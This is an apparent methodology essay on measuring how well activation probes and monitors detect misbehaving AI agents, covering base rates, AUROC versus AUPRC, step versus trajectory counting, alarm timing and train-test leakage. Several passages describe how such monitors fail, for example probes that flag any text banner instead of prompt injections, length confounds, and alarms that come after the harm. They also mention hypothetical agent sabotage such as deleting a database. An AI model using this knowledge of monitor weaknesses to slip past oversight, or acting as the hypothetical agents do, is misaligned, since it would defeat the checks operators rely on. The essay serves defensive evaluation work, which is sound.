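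The same problem arises in tools that predict which people will commit violence. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives approximate precisions for a tool with an AUROC of 0.70: 70% when half of the people go on to commit violence, 25% when a tenth do and 10% when 3% do. The last two figures are slightly high for a single fixed threshold, because a precision of 70% at a base rate of 50% implies a likelihood ratio of 2.33, which gives precisions of about 21% and 7% at the lower base rates.

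### Reweighting a balanced test set

A balanced test set is often a sensible choice. A random sample of 10,000 trajectories from the running example would contain about ten positives, so each one would move the measured TPR by ten percentage points. A set with 500 positives and 500 negatives measures TPR much more precisely. Its precision is wrong for deployment, but the evaluator can correct it by giving each negative a weight:

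weight = ((1 − π) / π) × (n₊ / n₋)

Here π is the base rate in deployment, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives in the test set. Suppose the monitor flags 400 of the 500 positives and 5 of the 500 negatives. The raw precision is 400/405, or 98.8%. With a base rate of 0.1%, each negative gets a weight of 999, so the five false alarms count as 4,995 and precision falls to 400/5,395, or 7.4%.

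The weights also magnify chance variation in the number of false alarms. With four false alarms instead of five, the corrected precision would be 9.1%, and with one it would be 28.6%. With none it would be 100%, but 500 harmless cases are too few to support that figure. The base rate is often a guess, so it makes sense to report the corrected precision for several values of π.

Reweighting corrects only the proportions of the two classes. It can't add kinds of harmless work that the test set lacks.

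### Easy and hard negatives

Suppose a test set contains hard negatives, such as authorised security tests that resemble attacks, and easy ones, such as requests to rename a file. If a share h of the negatives are hard, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = h × AUROC(hard) + (1 − h) × AUROC(easy)

The FPR at any threshold is the same kind of weighted average. Adding easy negatives therefore raises AUROC and lowers the FPR without changing how the probe ranks the hard cases.

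To put numbers on this, suppose that all scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the means are 1.5 for positives, 0 for hard negatives and −3 for easy ones. The probe is the same in every row below, and only the mix of negatives changes:

| Share of negatives that are hard | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | FPR on hard negatives at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.856 | 20% | 1% |
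| 10% | 0.985 | 59% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.998 | 97% | 63% |

The TPR at a fixed FPR is just as easy to inflate as AUROC. Adding easy negatives to the test set lowers the threshold for an overall FPR of 1%, so the monitor catches more positives but also flags more of the hard negatives.

The bottom row is accurate for an operator whose harmless traffic really is 99% easy. That operator would catch 97% of the misbehaviour, with 999 false alarms a day. But if the hard 1% came from a security team's authorised tests, the monitor would flag 63% of that team's runs. And if another operator's harmless traffic were all hard, the same threshold would flag 63% of it. An evaluator can warn of both problems by reporting the FPR separately for each kind of negative, much as Anthropic did for coding and general questions in its sleeper-agent study.

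Removing ambiguous cases has much the same effect as adding easy ones. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tests detectors on agent sessions, some of which include a poisoned tool or file. In some of these, the agent used the poisoned item but the study's check for a completed attack found no match. Under the strictest definition of a positive, the study drops such sessions if they left signs of the attack. Under a wider definition, it counts them as positives, which changes AUROC by between −0.045 and +0.010 across 21 combinations of detector and data, so the ranking is fairly robust to the definition. But neither definition counts these sessions as negatives, so an operator who wants alarms only on completed attacks can't tell from these AUROCs how many false alarms the sessions would cause.

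### Classes that differ by a surface feature

Negatives can also be easy to classify because of how the researchers built the test. If every positive contains a feature that no negative contains, a probe can separate the classes perfectly by detecting that feature, even if it has nothing to do with misbehaviour.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found a clear example in probes for prompt injection, described in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. They replayed 80 recorded web-browsing trajectories through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots as well as text, and planted a malicious instruction in one step of each. The attack had three versions, with the instruction in a banner on the screenshot, in the page's underlying text, or in a tool's reply. They trained a separate linear probe for each version and tested it on 20 trajectories, with 20 attacked steps and about 200 clean ones.

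The banner probe had an AUROC of 0.998, and it caught 95% of the attacks at an FPR of 0.5%. The researchers then put other banners on the same screenshots, in the same place, font and colour, and scored them with the same probe:

| Content of the banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of malicious banners against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | n/a |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
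| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Blank coloured rectangle | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe separated gibberish from clean steps as well as it separated attacks from clean steps, and it was close to chance at ranking attacks above gibberish. It seems to have learned mainly to detect banners with text on them. Browsing agents see many such banners on ordinary websites, so the FPR of 0.5% is probably a poor guide to how the probe would perform there.

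The probe may still respond partly to meaning, because the malicious banner scored higher than the harmless instruction in 18 of the 20 matched pairs. However, the study used only five different harmless instructions, and with 20 test trajectories the 95% interval for the 0.489 figure is 0.327 to 0.647. The scrambled text also kept the attacks' punctuation and mix of capitals, so the probe could be reacting to typography. Li and colleagues added these comparisons after seeing the 0.998 figure and present them as a case study of one model and one dataset.

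The probes had lower AUROCs on the two kinds of text injection, 0.705 for page text and 0.771 for tool replies, but a classifier given only four numbers about each step, and none of its content, reached 1.000 on both. One of the numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and the clean version of the same step, which is always zero for clean steps and always positive when an attack has been inserted. A live monitor has no clean copy to compare with, so this classifier would be useless in practice, but its perfect score shows that length alone separates the classes in this test. When Li and colleagues compared malicious text with harmless text of about the same length, the probes' AUROCs fell to 0.355 and 0.362, which means the probes ranked the harmless text higher more often than not.

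A simple baseline can reveal this kind of problem before anyone trains a probe. The LessWrong post *probing for calibrated rare action* trained a classifier that used only the words in each prompt. An AUROC above 0.75, a limit set in advance, would count against the dataset. The classifier reached 0.90, mostly because of task words such as "hex" and "ascii". A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on those prompts would give no evidence of detecting anything beyond vocabulary.

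Some probes do pass such a check. According to *probing is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the deception probes published by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still beat a surface-feature baseline on a dataset not used to tune them.

### The dispute over AUPRC

Many researchers respond to imbalance by replacing AUROC with AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall (another name for TPR) as the threshold varies. AUPRC is therefore the average precision over all levels of recall. A common way to calculate it is to set the threshold just below each positive in turn and take the mean of the resulting precisions. For the ten scores used earlier to draw an ROC curve, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/8, which gives an AUPRC of 0.73. The 4/8 includes a false alarm on the harmless trajectory that ties with the lowest positive at a score of 3.

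Replacing each negative with ten copies gives 60 negatives and still four positives. The probe ranks the cases as before, and AUROC, which counts a tie as half a correctly ordered pair, stays at 18.5/24, or 0.77. But the precisions become 1/1, 2/12, 3/13 and 4/44, and AUPRC falls to 0.37.

Even the values for useless detectors depend on the base rate. Random scores give an AUPRC roughly equal to the base rate, so 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.001 in the running example. A detector that ranks every negative above every positive still gets more than zero, because its precision at full recall equals the base rate. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) derives the lowest possible precision at each recall r, which is rπ/(1 − π + rπ). Averaging this over all recalls gives the lowest possible AUPRC:

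minimum AUPRC = 1 + ((1 − π) / π) × ln(1 − π)

The lowest possible AUPRC is 0.31 at a base rate of 50% and 0.005 at 1%. An AUPRC of 0.3 is therefore below the minimum for a balanced test set, but far above chance when positives are rare.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that this dependence is an advantage. They compare two sets of 20 cases, one with ten positives and the other with five. A classifier with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% has an accuracy of 60% on both, but its precision is 60% on the balanced set and 33% on the imbalanced one. Readers who see only an ROC plot may overlook this difference, whereas precision directly measures the share of alarms that are correct. The argument applies only if the test set has the same base rate as the population, which Saito and Rehmsmeier describe as the ideal. A monitor's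 AUPRC on a balanced test set doesn't predict its precision in deployment any better than its AUROC does.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. They write both measures as averages over thresholds t set at the scores of the positives:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / alarm rate(t)]

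The alarm rate is the share of all cases, positive and negative, that score above the threshold t. Dividing by it gives false positives more weight at high thresholds, where alarms are rare. A false positive counts 100 times as much when the threshold flags one case in 1,000 as when it flags one in ten.

If six cases ranked from highest to lowest score are negative, positive, negative, negative, negative, positive, the AUROC is 0.375 and the AUPRC is 0.42. Swapping either the top two cases or the bottom two corrects one wrongly ordered pair and raises AUROC to 0.5. But swapping the top two raises AUPRC to 0.67, while swapping the bottom two raises it only to 0.45.

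McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes are more harmful, and that class imbalance doesn't determine it. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms do much more harm than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern. They recommend AUROC when misses do more harm, or when nobody knows yet how the classifier will be used.

They also prove, under some assumptions, that AUPRC favours improvements in groups with a high base rate. In one simulation, two groups had base rates of 5% and 1%, and they repeatedly shuffled the scores slightly and kept the best of 15 versions. Choosing by AUPRC improved the ranking in the 5% group but worsened it in the 1% group, while choosing by AUROC improved it in both. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, and closer to the prediction where the base rates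 differed more. If an operator's coding agents misbehave more often than its research agents, selecting probes by AUPRC could likewise favour improvements on the coding agents.

The belief that AUPRC suits imbalanced data has spread partly through careless citation. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

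Saito and Rehmsmeier's argument for AUPRC is stronger when two classifiers have the same AUROC but one ranks the top cases much better. AUPRC can tell them apart, and an operator with a tight limit on alarms cares most about the top of the ranking. But Richardson and colleagues simulated such a pair and found that partial AUROC, computed over FPRs up to 10%, also separated them and gave the same values at every base rate. The TPR at a fixed FPR has the same advantage. Either metric is better than AUPRC for comparing monitors across datasets, and precision at the expected base rate is more useful for staffing reviews.

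### Dividing AUPRC by the base rate

Some researchers try to correct for the base rate by dividing AUPRC by it, so that random scores get about 1 on any dataset. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, a study of probes that detect faulty tool calls.

In one study, researchers gave 18 language models 750 function-calling tasks each and labelled every call as correct or as one of six kinds of error, such as a wrong argument value or an invented tool name. They then trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each call, with errors as positives. The main analysis left out models that made errors on 20% or more of the tasks. Probes on most of the remaining models had AUROCs above 0.80. AUROC was about 0.06 higher for probes on models with 70 billion parameters than for those on models with about 8 billion, and normalized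 AUPRC was about 2 higher.

The gap in normalized AUPRC between the larger and smaller models is hard to interpret because the larger models made fewer errors. A perfect probe has an AUPRC of 1, so its normalized AUPRC is 1 divided by the error rate. From the error rates that Yeats and colleagues report, this maximum averages 9.2 for the four 70B models and 6.9 for the nine smaller ones. Perfect probes would therefore produce a gap of about 2.2, slightly more than the gap in the study.

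Dividing AUPRC by the base rate doesn't remove its dependence on the base rate, because the two aren't proportional. In the ten-score example, the normalized value is 0.73/0.4, or 1.8. With ten copies of each negative, it is 0.37/0.0625, or 6.0, although the probe ranks the cases the same way. Richardson and colleagues also tried subtracting the base rate and rescaling AUPRC between the base rate and 1, and neither removed the dependence.

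The other measures in the study still support the conclusion that probes do better on larger models. At a threshold that caught 90% of the errors, probes in the later layers flagged about 34% of correct calls in the 70B models and 50–60% in the smaller ones. Yeats and colleagues also trained probes on some kinds of error and tested them on others, and AUROC stayed above 0.75 for many of the models. All these estimates rest on few positives. Each model's test set had about 225 calls, and for the models in this comparison only 20 to 37 of those were errors.

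### Training with a handful of positives

A developer who has caught an agent misbehaving only three times must also train the probe on those three cases. The developer can match them with three harmless examples or use all the harmless examples available.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared the two approaches on two tasks. For spam detection they probed Gemma-2-9b as it read emails, with up to 1,750 negatives. For dishonesty they probed Llama-3.3-70B on a benchmark that pressures a model into contradicting what it believes, with up to 340 negatives. They repeated the training with ten random splits of the data. The table shows how much the extra negatives improved the average result of the five probe types with the highest AUROC:

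| Test data | Training positives | Change in AUROC | Change in TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Honesty benchmark | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Honesty benchmark | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Text messages (trained on emails) | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Text messages (trained on emails) | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

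Extra negatives helped most when positives were scarcest. The researchers weighted the training loss for their linear probes so that each class counted equally in total, which keeps 1,750 harmless emails from outweighing a single spam email. The extra negatives plausibly helped because they covered more of the variation in harmless text, making the probe less likely to mistake an accidental feature of three positives for the behaviour itself.

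The gain didn't carry over reliably to new data. When probes trained on emails were used to detect spam in text messages, the extra negatives lowered the TPR at 1% FPR, even in the case where they slightly raised AUROC. The probes may have learned the details of harmless emails at the expense of learning what makes a message spam.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives with this generated spam raised AUROC by 0.026 and the TPR at 1% FPR by 10.4 points on average, about as much as doubling the real examples. Increasing the positives tenfold or twentyfold generally made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to fit the style of the generated text.

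The researchers made half of each test set positive so that imbalance wouldn't skew the results. Neither of their two measures depends on the base rate, so the practical benefit was having more positive examples to measure on. They also kept only cases where the model itself appeared to know the right answer, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

Spam is plentiful, so Tyagi and Heimersheim could train on three examples and still test on many others. A developer with only three known cases of sabotage could train a probe the same way, but would have no cases left to measure its TPR on.

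## Counting alarms by token, step or trajectory

The right unit for counting alarms on agent data depends on what each alarm makes the operator or user do. If any alarm sends the whole trajectory to a reviewer, ten alarms in one trajectory lead to only one review, so the unit is the trajectory. The unit is the step if each alarm blocks a tool call or prompts the user for confirmation, because every alarm is then a separate interruption.

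Here are four trajectories of four steps each:

| Trajectory | Step scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A, misbehaviour at step 3 | 1, 2, 7, 2 | 7 |
| B, misbehaviour at step 3 | 1, 5, 3, 2 | 5 |
| C, harmless | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 2 |
| D, harmless | 2, 1, 6, 2 | 6 |

Suppose that a step raises an alarm when it scores above 4, and that the highest step score becomes the trajectory's score. The same 16 numbers then give two different sets of results:

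| Unit | Positives | Negatives | TPR | FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 2 | 14 | 50% | 14% | 0.93 |
| Trajectory | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 0.75 |

In trajectory B, the monitor flags step 2, which is harmless, and misses the bad step that follows. That is a false alarm and a miss when counted by step, but a hit when counted by trajectory. A reviewer who reads all of B will still find the misbehaviour, but an automatic rule that blocks single tool calls would have blocked the harmless call and allowed the bad one.

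### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose each harmless step has a probability p of raising an alarm. If the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps of a harmless trajectory stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one alarm is:

trajectory FPR = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 50, this is 39.5%. In the running example, about 39,500 harmless trajectories a day would raise an alarm, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take almost 3,300 hours.

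Steps in one trajectory are rarely independent, but two limits hold however they are related. The trajectory FPR can't be lower than p, because an alarm at the first step is already enough to flag the trajectory. It can't be higher than n × p, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. Gao states the result as a range from p to min(1, np). For p = 1%:

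| Steps (n) | Lower limit | Independent steps | Upper limit | Step FPR needed for a 1% trajectory FPR, if steps are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% | 0.10% |
| 50 | 1% | 39.5% | 50% | 0.020% |
| 200 | 1% | 86.6% | 100% | 0.0050% |

The trajectory FPR is probably lower in practice than the figure for independent steps, because false alarms tend to cluster in unusual work. Suppose 4% of harmless trajectories are authorised security tests in which a quarter of the steps raise an alarm, and no other harmless step does. The step FPR is still 1%, but the trajectory FPR is about 4% instead of 39.5%. The step FPR doesn't determine the trajectory FPR, and Gao points out that collecting more step-level data doesn't help. The evaluator has to take the highest score in each harmless trajectory and count how many of those scores exceed the threshold.

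An operator who can't do this can divide the target trajectory FPR by the number of steps. For a target of 1% over 50 steps, a step FPR of 0.02% keeps the trajectory FPR at or below 1%, regardless of how false alarms on different steps depend on each other. The lower step FPR also reduces the TPR. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on steps, and its scores for good and bad steps are normally distributed with equal variance, it catches 50% of bad steps at a step FPR of 1% but only 11% at 0.02%.

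Long trajectories account for most of the false alarms, so false alarms mostly affect people who give agents long tasks. If half of the harmless trajectories have 10 steps and half have 90, a monitor with a step FPR of 1% flags 9.6% of the short ones and 59.5% of the long ones (again treating steps as independent). The long ones make up 86% of the flagged trajectories.

### Length and the combining rule

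The formula above describes a monitor that flags a trajectory when its highest-scoring step passes the threshold. If the monitor averages the step scores, a single bad step becomes harder to detect in longer trajectories, because its effect on the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/n while the random variation shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. If misbehaviour raises every step's score a little, longer trajectories become easier to classify, because the rise in the mean stays the same while the variation shrinks.

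The table gives the TPR at a trajectory FPR of 1% for both kinds of misbehaviour. Harmless step scores are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is set separately for each trajectory length.

| Steps | One step raised by 4: mean | One step raised by 4: maximum | Every step raised by 0.5: mean | Every step raised by 0.5: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 82% | 23% | 5% |
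| 50 | 4% | 68% | 89% | 6% |
| 200 | 2% | 55% | over 99% | 7% |

Using one threshold for runs of all lengths makes this worse. A threshold on the maximum score that flags 1% of harmless 10-step runs flags 18% of harmless 200-step runs. The equivalent threshold on the mean is about 0.74, but a single bad step raises the mean of a 200-step run by only 0.02, so the monitor would almost never flag that run. The Gemini probes described earlier failed on long prompts in the same two ways.

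A maximum of windowed averages lies between the two. It detects a sustained rise better than the plain maximum does, but is worse at detecting a single high step. With a window of four steps, four steps in a row that each rise by 2 lift the window's average by 2, which is four of that average's standard deviations. A single step raised by 4 lifts it by only 1, or two standard deviations. Longer trajectories contain more windows, so false alarms still accumulate.

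In training, He and colleagues average the eight highest-scoring windows, which can overlap. A single token with a very high score raises all 16 windows that contain it, so the top eight could all come from that one place. Their penalty on uneven scores in harmless conversations partly counters this. Text length also matters, because eight windows are nearly 3% of the windows in a 300-token text, about the average length of their general high-stakes examples, but under 0.3% in a 3,000-token text, about the average length of their weapons-related ones.

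Another rule, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total of each score minus an allowance, and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. Several moderately high scores close together can raise an alarm that none of them would raise alone. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses this rule on records of agents' steps, without activations, and reports detecting 71% of failures at a 5% false-alarm budget.

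### When length gives the answer away

If harmful runs are longer than harmless ones, a probe can seem to work even when its scores are meaningless. Suppose harmful runs have 100 steps, harmless runs have 25, every step gets a random score, and each run is scored by its highest step. In a pair with one run of each kind, the highest of the 125 scores is equally likely to fall on any step, so it falls in the harmful run with probability 100/125. Scoring runs by their maximum therefore gives an AUROC of 0.80.

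When each run is scored by the mean of its step scores, an uninformative monitor's AUROC stays at 0.5, but its TPR at a low FPR can still mislead. If harmful runs last 25 steps and benign runs last 100, the harmful runs' means have twice the standard deviation, so more of them are extreme. With normally distributed scores, the monitor flags 12% of harmful runs at an FPR of 1%, instead of the 1% expected from an uninformative monitor.

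Such differences are common in agent data. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained monitors to warn from the text record of a run that it is about to fail its task. The numbers of runs and steps they give for their test data imply these average lengths:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Web browsing | 9.8 steps | 8.2 steps |
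| τ²-Bench | Customer-service dialogue | 20.0 steps | 13.3 steps |
| SkillsBench | Coding | 34.6 steps | 27.3 steps |
| TerminalBench | Command line | 40.9 steps | 26.8 steps |

If every TerminalBench run had the average length for its outcome, the maximum of random scores would separate failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.60. Failing a task is not misbehaviour, but misbehaving runs could also differ in length, for example because the agent keeps retrying or the test ends as soon as the harm is done.

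The simplest check is to use the number of steps as the score and calculate its AUROC and its TPR at the chosen FPR, first treating longer runs as more suspicious, then shorter ones. If length alone does almost as well as the probe, the probe's results are weak evidence that it detects harm. The evaluator can then compare harmful runs only with harmless runs of similar length, by matching them one to one or by sorting runs into length bands and averaging the results. A third option is to score every run after the same number of steps, say ten, which is also closer to how a live monitor is used.

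Length may be a genuine signal of misbehavior if misbehaving agents take longer. But an operator can count steps without a probe, and the signal disappears if an agent misbehaves quickly.

### Inherited labels and mixed curves

Two errors in counting can change a result beyond recognition. Take the trajectories of the running example, with 50 steps each and one bad step in each bad trajectory. Suppose a probe catches 80% of bad steps at a step FPR of 1%, with independent steps and equally spread normal scores. The table shows what an evaluator would report under four ways of counting, and the AUROC that random scores would get:

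| Way of counting | TPR | FPR | AUROC | AUROC of random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, each with its own label | 80% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Steps, each with its trajectory's label | 2.6% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Trajectories, scored by their highest step | 88% | 39.5% | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| TPR by trajectory, FPR by step | 88% | 1% | 0.996 | 0.98 |

In the second row, every step inherits its trajectory's label, so 4,900 of the 5,000 steps labeled positive are harmless. The probe flags 80 of the 100 bad steps and 49 of the harmless ones, so its TPR appears to be 129/5,000, or about 2.6%, instead of 80%.

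Inherited labels can also make a probe look better than it is. If every bad trajectory contains a planted email, for example, a probe that detects emails may score every step of those trajectories highly. It would then have a high step-level AUROC even if it couldn't distinguish the bad step from the other 49. Comparing the probe's scores on bad and harmless steps from the same trajectory would reveal this.

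The last row measures detection per trajectory but false positives per step. A bad trajectory counts as caught if any of its 50 steps passes the threshold, while each harmless step is counted separately. Random scores would therefore catch 39.5% of bad trajectories at an FPR of 1%, and their AUROC would be n/(n + 1), where n is the number of steps, or 50/51 here. This AUROC approaches 1 as trajectories get longer, so readers who see a very high AUROC for long agent runs should check that both axes use the same unit.

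Labelling individual steps avoids the first error but takes work. *AgentForesight* trains an auditor to raise an alarm at the earliest decisive error, and it labels the step where each unsafe run went wrong by having several language models agree on it. Some harms have no such step, because they build up from actions that would each be acceptable alone. For those, the trajectory is the smallest unit with a meaningful label.

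### Alarms that come too late

Scoring a trajectory by its highest step ignores when that step occurred. If an agent deletes a database at step 20 and the monitor raises its alarm at step 21, the trajectory still counts as a true positive in an offline evaluation. The alarm may help an investigator, but it came too late to prevent the deletion. Suppose 30 of the 80 daily hits in the running example come only after the harm. The TPR is still 80%, but the monitor can prevent at most 50 of the 100 incidents, and fewer if the agent keeps working while a reviewer checks the alarm.

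To measure prevention, an evaluator therefore needs to record the step at which the harm happens and count only alarms raised before the harmful action takes effect. Some of these alarms may be due to chance. If a bad trajectory has 25 harmless steps before the bad one, a step FPR of 1% gives a 22% chance of an alarm during those steps, even if the probe can't predict the harm. So the evaluator also needs to compare the share of bad trajectories caught early with the share of harmless trajectories flagged over the same number of steps.

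Huang and colleagues measured both detection and timing, counting only alarms raised before a run's last step. They aimed to flag at most 10% of successful runs. Their "lead" is the share of a failed run remaining at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with missed runs counted as zero. One version of the training labels marked the last four steps of a failed run as positive, and another marked every step.

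| Benchmark | Positive steps in training | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs caught | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Last four | 7.4% | 51% | 3.5% |
| WebArena | All | 9.1% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | Last four | 12.3% | 99.7% | 17% |
| τ²-Bench | All | 10.8% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | Last four | 9.0% | 74% | 5.9% |
| SkillsBench | All | 10.1% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | Last four | 9.5% | 96% | 22% |
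| TerminalBench | All | 10.9% | 88% | 62% |

A monitor can catch most failures without catching them early. A much simpler baseline, which measures how unusual the mix of tool calls is, caught every failed TerminalBench run while flagging only 6.9% of successful ones. Its lead time was 4.2% of the run, which is less than two steps in a 41-step run. The project page for the first version of Huang and colleagues' paper, from May 2026, reports that the main monitor caught 95% of failed SkillsBench runs but only 3.9% of them early.

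Inherited labels did well here because the monitor's target was the outcome of the whole run. But some of the long lead times may come from the task rather than the agent's behaviour. Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, and TerminalBench has only 89 tasks for more than 34,000 runs, so a monitor could learn which tasks usually end in failure and raise an alarm as soon as it detects one. Huang and colleagues note that they haven't measured performance on unseen tasks. A 10% false-alarm rate is also high for a monitor whose alarms go to people, since it would mean 9,990 false alarms a day in the running example.

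Counting missed runs as zero is sensible. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) instead reports detection delay, the average share of steps completed before a correct alarm. This average leaves out the unsafe runs that the monitor misses, so a monitor can improve its delay by missing runs it would otherwise have caught late.

### Early detection without a false-alarm limit

*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to probe-based monitoring. It feeds an agent's trajectory to a second language model, reads that model's activations at each step and updates an estimate of the risk that the trajectory will turn out unsafe. The paper reports an early detection rate, which is the share of unsafe trajectories flagged before the final step, with no limit on false alarms. On ATBench, a set of 1,000 tool-use trajectories, Qwen3-4B prompted as a judge had a higher early detection rate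 than TRACES built on Llama-3.1-8B (54% against 41%), even though the judge labelled every complete trajectory unsafe.

For several versions of their own system, Li and colleagues also report the precision of early alarms, which makes it possible to work out the false alarms. The published percentages fit a test set of 99 unsafe and 101 safe trajectories, which agrees with the size of the benchmark and the 20% share held out for testing:

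| Version | Unsafe trajectories flagged early | Safe trajectories flagged early |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 41 of 99 (41%) | 13 of 101 (13%) |
| Activations only, without the learned risk patterns | 38 of 99 (38%) | 10 of 101 (10%) |
| Without features for the change between steps | 35 of 99 (35%) | 6 of 101 (6%) |
| Each step scored separately | 23 of 99 (23%) | 1 of 101 (1%) |
| Every step trained on its trajectory's label | 86 of 99 (87%) | 66 of 101 (65%) |

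Li and colleagues conclude from the fourth row that scoring steps separately misses risks that develop over time. But that version also raised far fewer false alarms, so part of the difference may come from a stricter threshold. At the full system's rates, the running example would have about 12,900 false alarms a day and 41 early detections, compared with about 990 and 23 when steps are scored separately. A fair comparison would set each design's threshold to give the same trajectory FPR.

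The inherited labels in the last row raised both kinds of alarm sharply. The version trained on them learned to treat the early steps of unsafe trajectories as unsafe, whereas the full system gives those steps little or no weight as positives. On a second benchmark, ASSE-Safety, inherited labels instead lowered the early detection rate from 39% to 27% at almost the same precision.

Li and colleagues also report a threshold-free measure, the average AUROC after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of each trajectory. It was 0.78 for the full system and 0.76 for separately scored steps, a much smaller gap than in early detection. But the percentage completed can't be calculated while a run is still in progress. The same percentage also covers more steps in a longer run. For example, 20% is two steps of a 10-step run and eight of a 40-step run. If unsafe runs are longer, the monitor therefore has more steps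 to score from them than from safe runs at each comparison. Scoring all runs after the same number of steps would avoid both problems.

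## Correlated steps, related trajectories and the effective sample size

A test set of 1,000 scored steps may come from only 20 agent trajectories. Steps in one trajectory share a task, a system prompt and a growing record of earlier steps, so a probe that scores one harmless step too high will often score nearby steps too high as well. Separate trajectories can also be related, because they may repeat the same task or use tasks written from one template, which share wording and structure even if the file names differ.

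This dependence causes two problems. If related cases end up in both the training and test data, which is called leakage, the probe can recognise them and its measured performance is too high. If the evaluator treats related test cases as independent, the confidence interval is too narrow.

Leakage between training and test data and correlation among test steps need separate remedies. Splitting the data by task prevents the leakage, but the test steps are still correlated with each other. Widening the interval doesn't correct an estimate that leakage has inflated. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) applies both remedies, keeping all of a patient's images on one side of the split and then resampling whole patients to compute the interval.

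### Recognising the task instead of the behaviour

The worst case is a random split of steps. If 80% of all steps go into the training set, a 50-step trajectory almost certainly has steps in both the training and test sets. Step 21 has nearly the same context as step 20, so their activations are likely to be similar. If every step also inherits its trajectory's label, a probe can predict the label by identifying the trajectory, and it could reach an AUROC of 1 without detecting any misbehaviour.

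A random split of whole trajectories can still leak the task. Suppose an agent attempts 40 tasks many times each. It misbehaves in 90% of its runs on half of the tasks and in 10% of its runs on the others. A probe that recognises only the task can learn these rates and use them as scores. A positive comes from a high-rate task with probability 0.9, and a negative does so with probability 0.1, so counting ties as half gives:

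AUROC = 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

On new tasks, the same probe would have an AUROC of about 0.5.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured the effect on agent data, though its detectors read tool calls instead of activations. The main dataset has 605 benign and 3,797 attacked sessions from only 80 tasks. Different tasks use different tools, so a detector can learn which tools go with which task. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) made a similar comparison for detectors that read a model's hidden states to identify false answers. Its questions are about scientists, and the grouped split keeps all questions about the same scientist together.

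| Detector | AUROC, random split | AUROC, grouped split |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and other metadata (Zavrak) | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content of tool calls (Zavrak) | 0.992 | 0.891 |
| Small neural network on Llama's hidden states (*When the Wrong Key Wins*) | 0.904 | 0.765 |
| Perturbation method on Llama (*When the Wrong Key Wins*) | 0.917 | 0.908 |

In the last two rows, the two methods score almost the same under a random split but are 0.143 apart under the grouped split. Leakage can therefore hide a real difference between two detectors, because it inflates some detectors' scores much more than others'.

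Overlap between training and test data doesn't always inflate the result. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in a published refusal-prediction benchmark also appeared in its training set. The activation probe's AUROC was 0.934 on all 969 requests and 0.942 on the 762 that were not in the training set. The overlap doesn't seem to have raised the AUROC, but Gao could only establish that by removing the repeated requests.

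### Choosing what to keep together

A grouped split assigns whole groups to the training, calibration or test set. The choice of group determines what kind of new data the result applies to:

| Unit kept together | What the probe may still recognise | New data the result applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Step | The trajectory | More steps from the same runs |
| Trajectory | The task | New runs of known tasks |
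| Task | The template or scenario | New tasks of a known kind |
| Scenario | Features common to the whole benchmark | New scenarios of the same general design |

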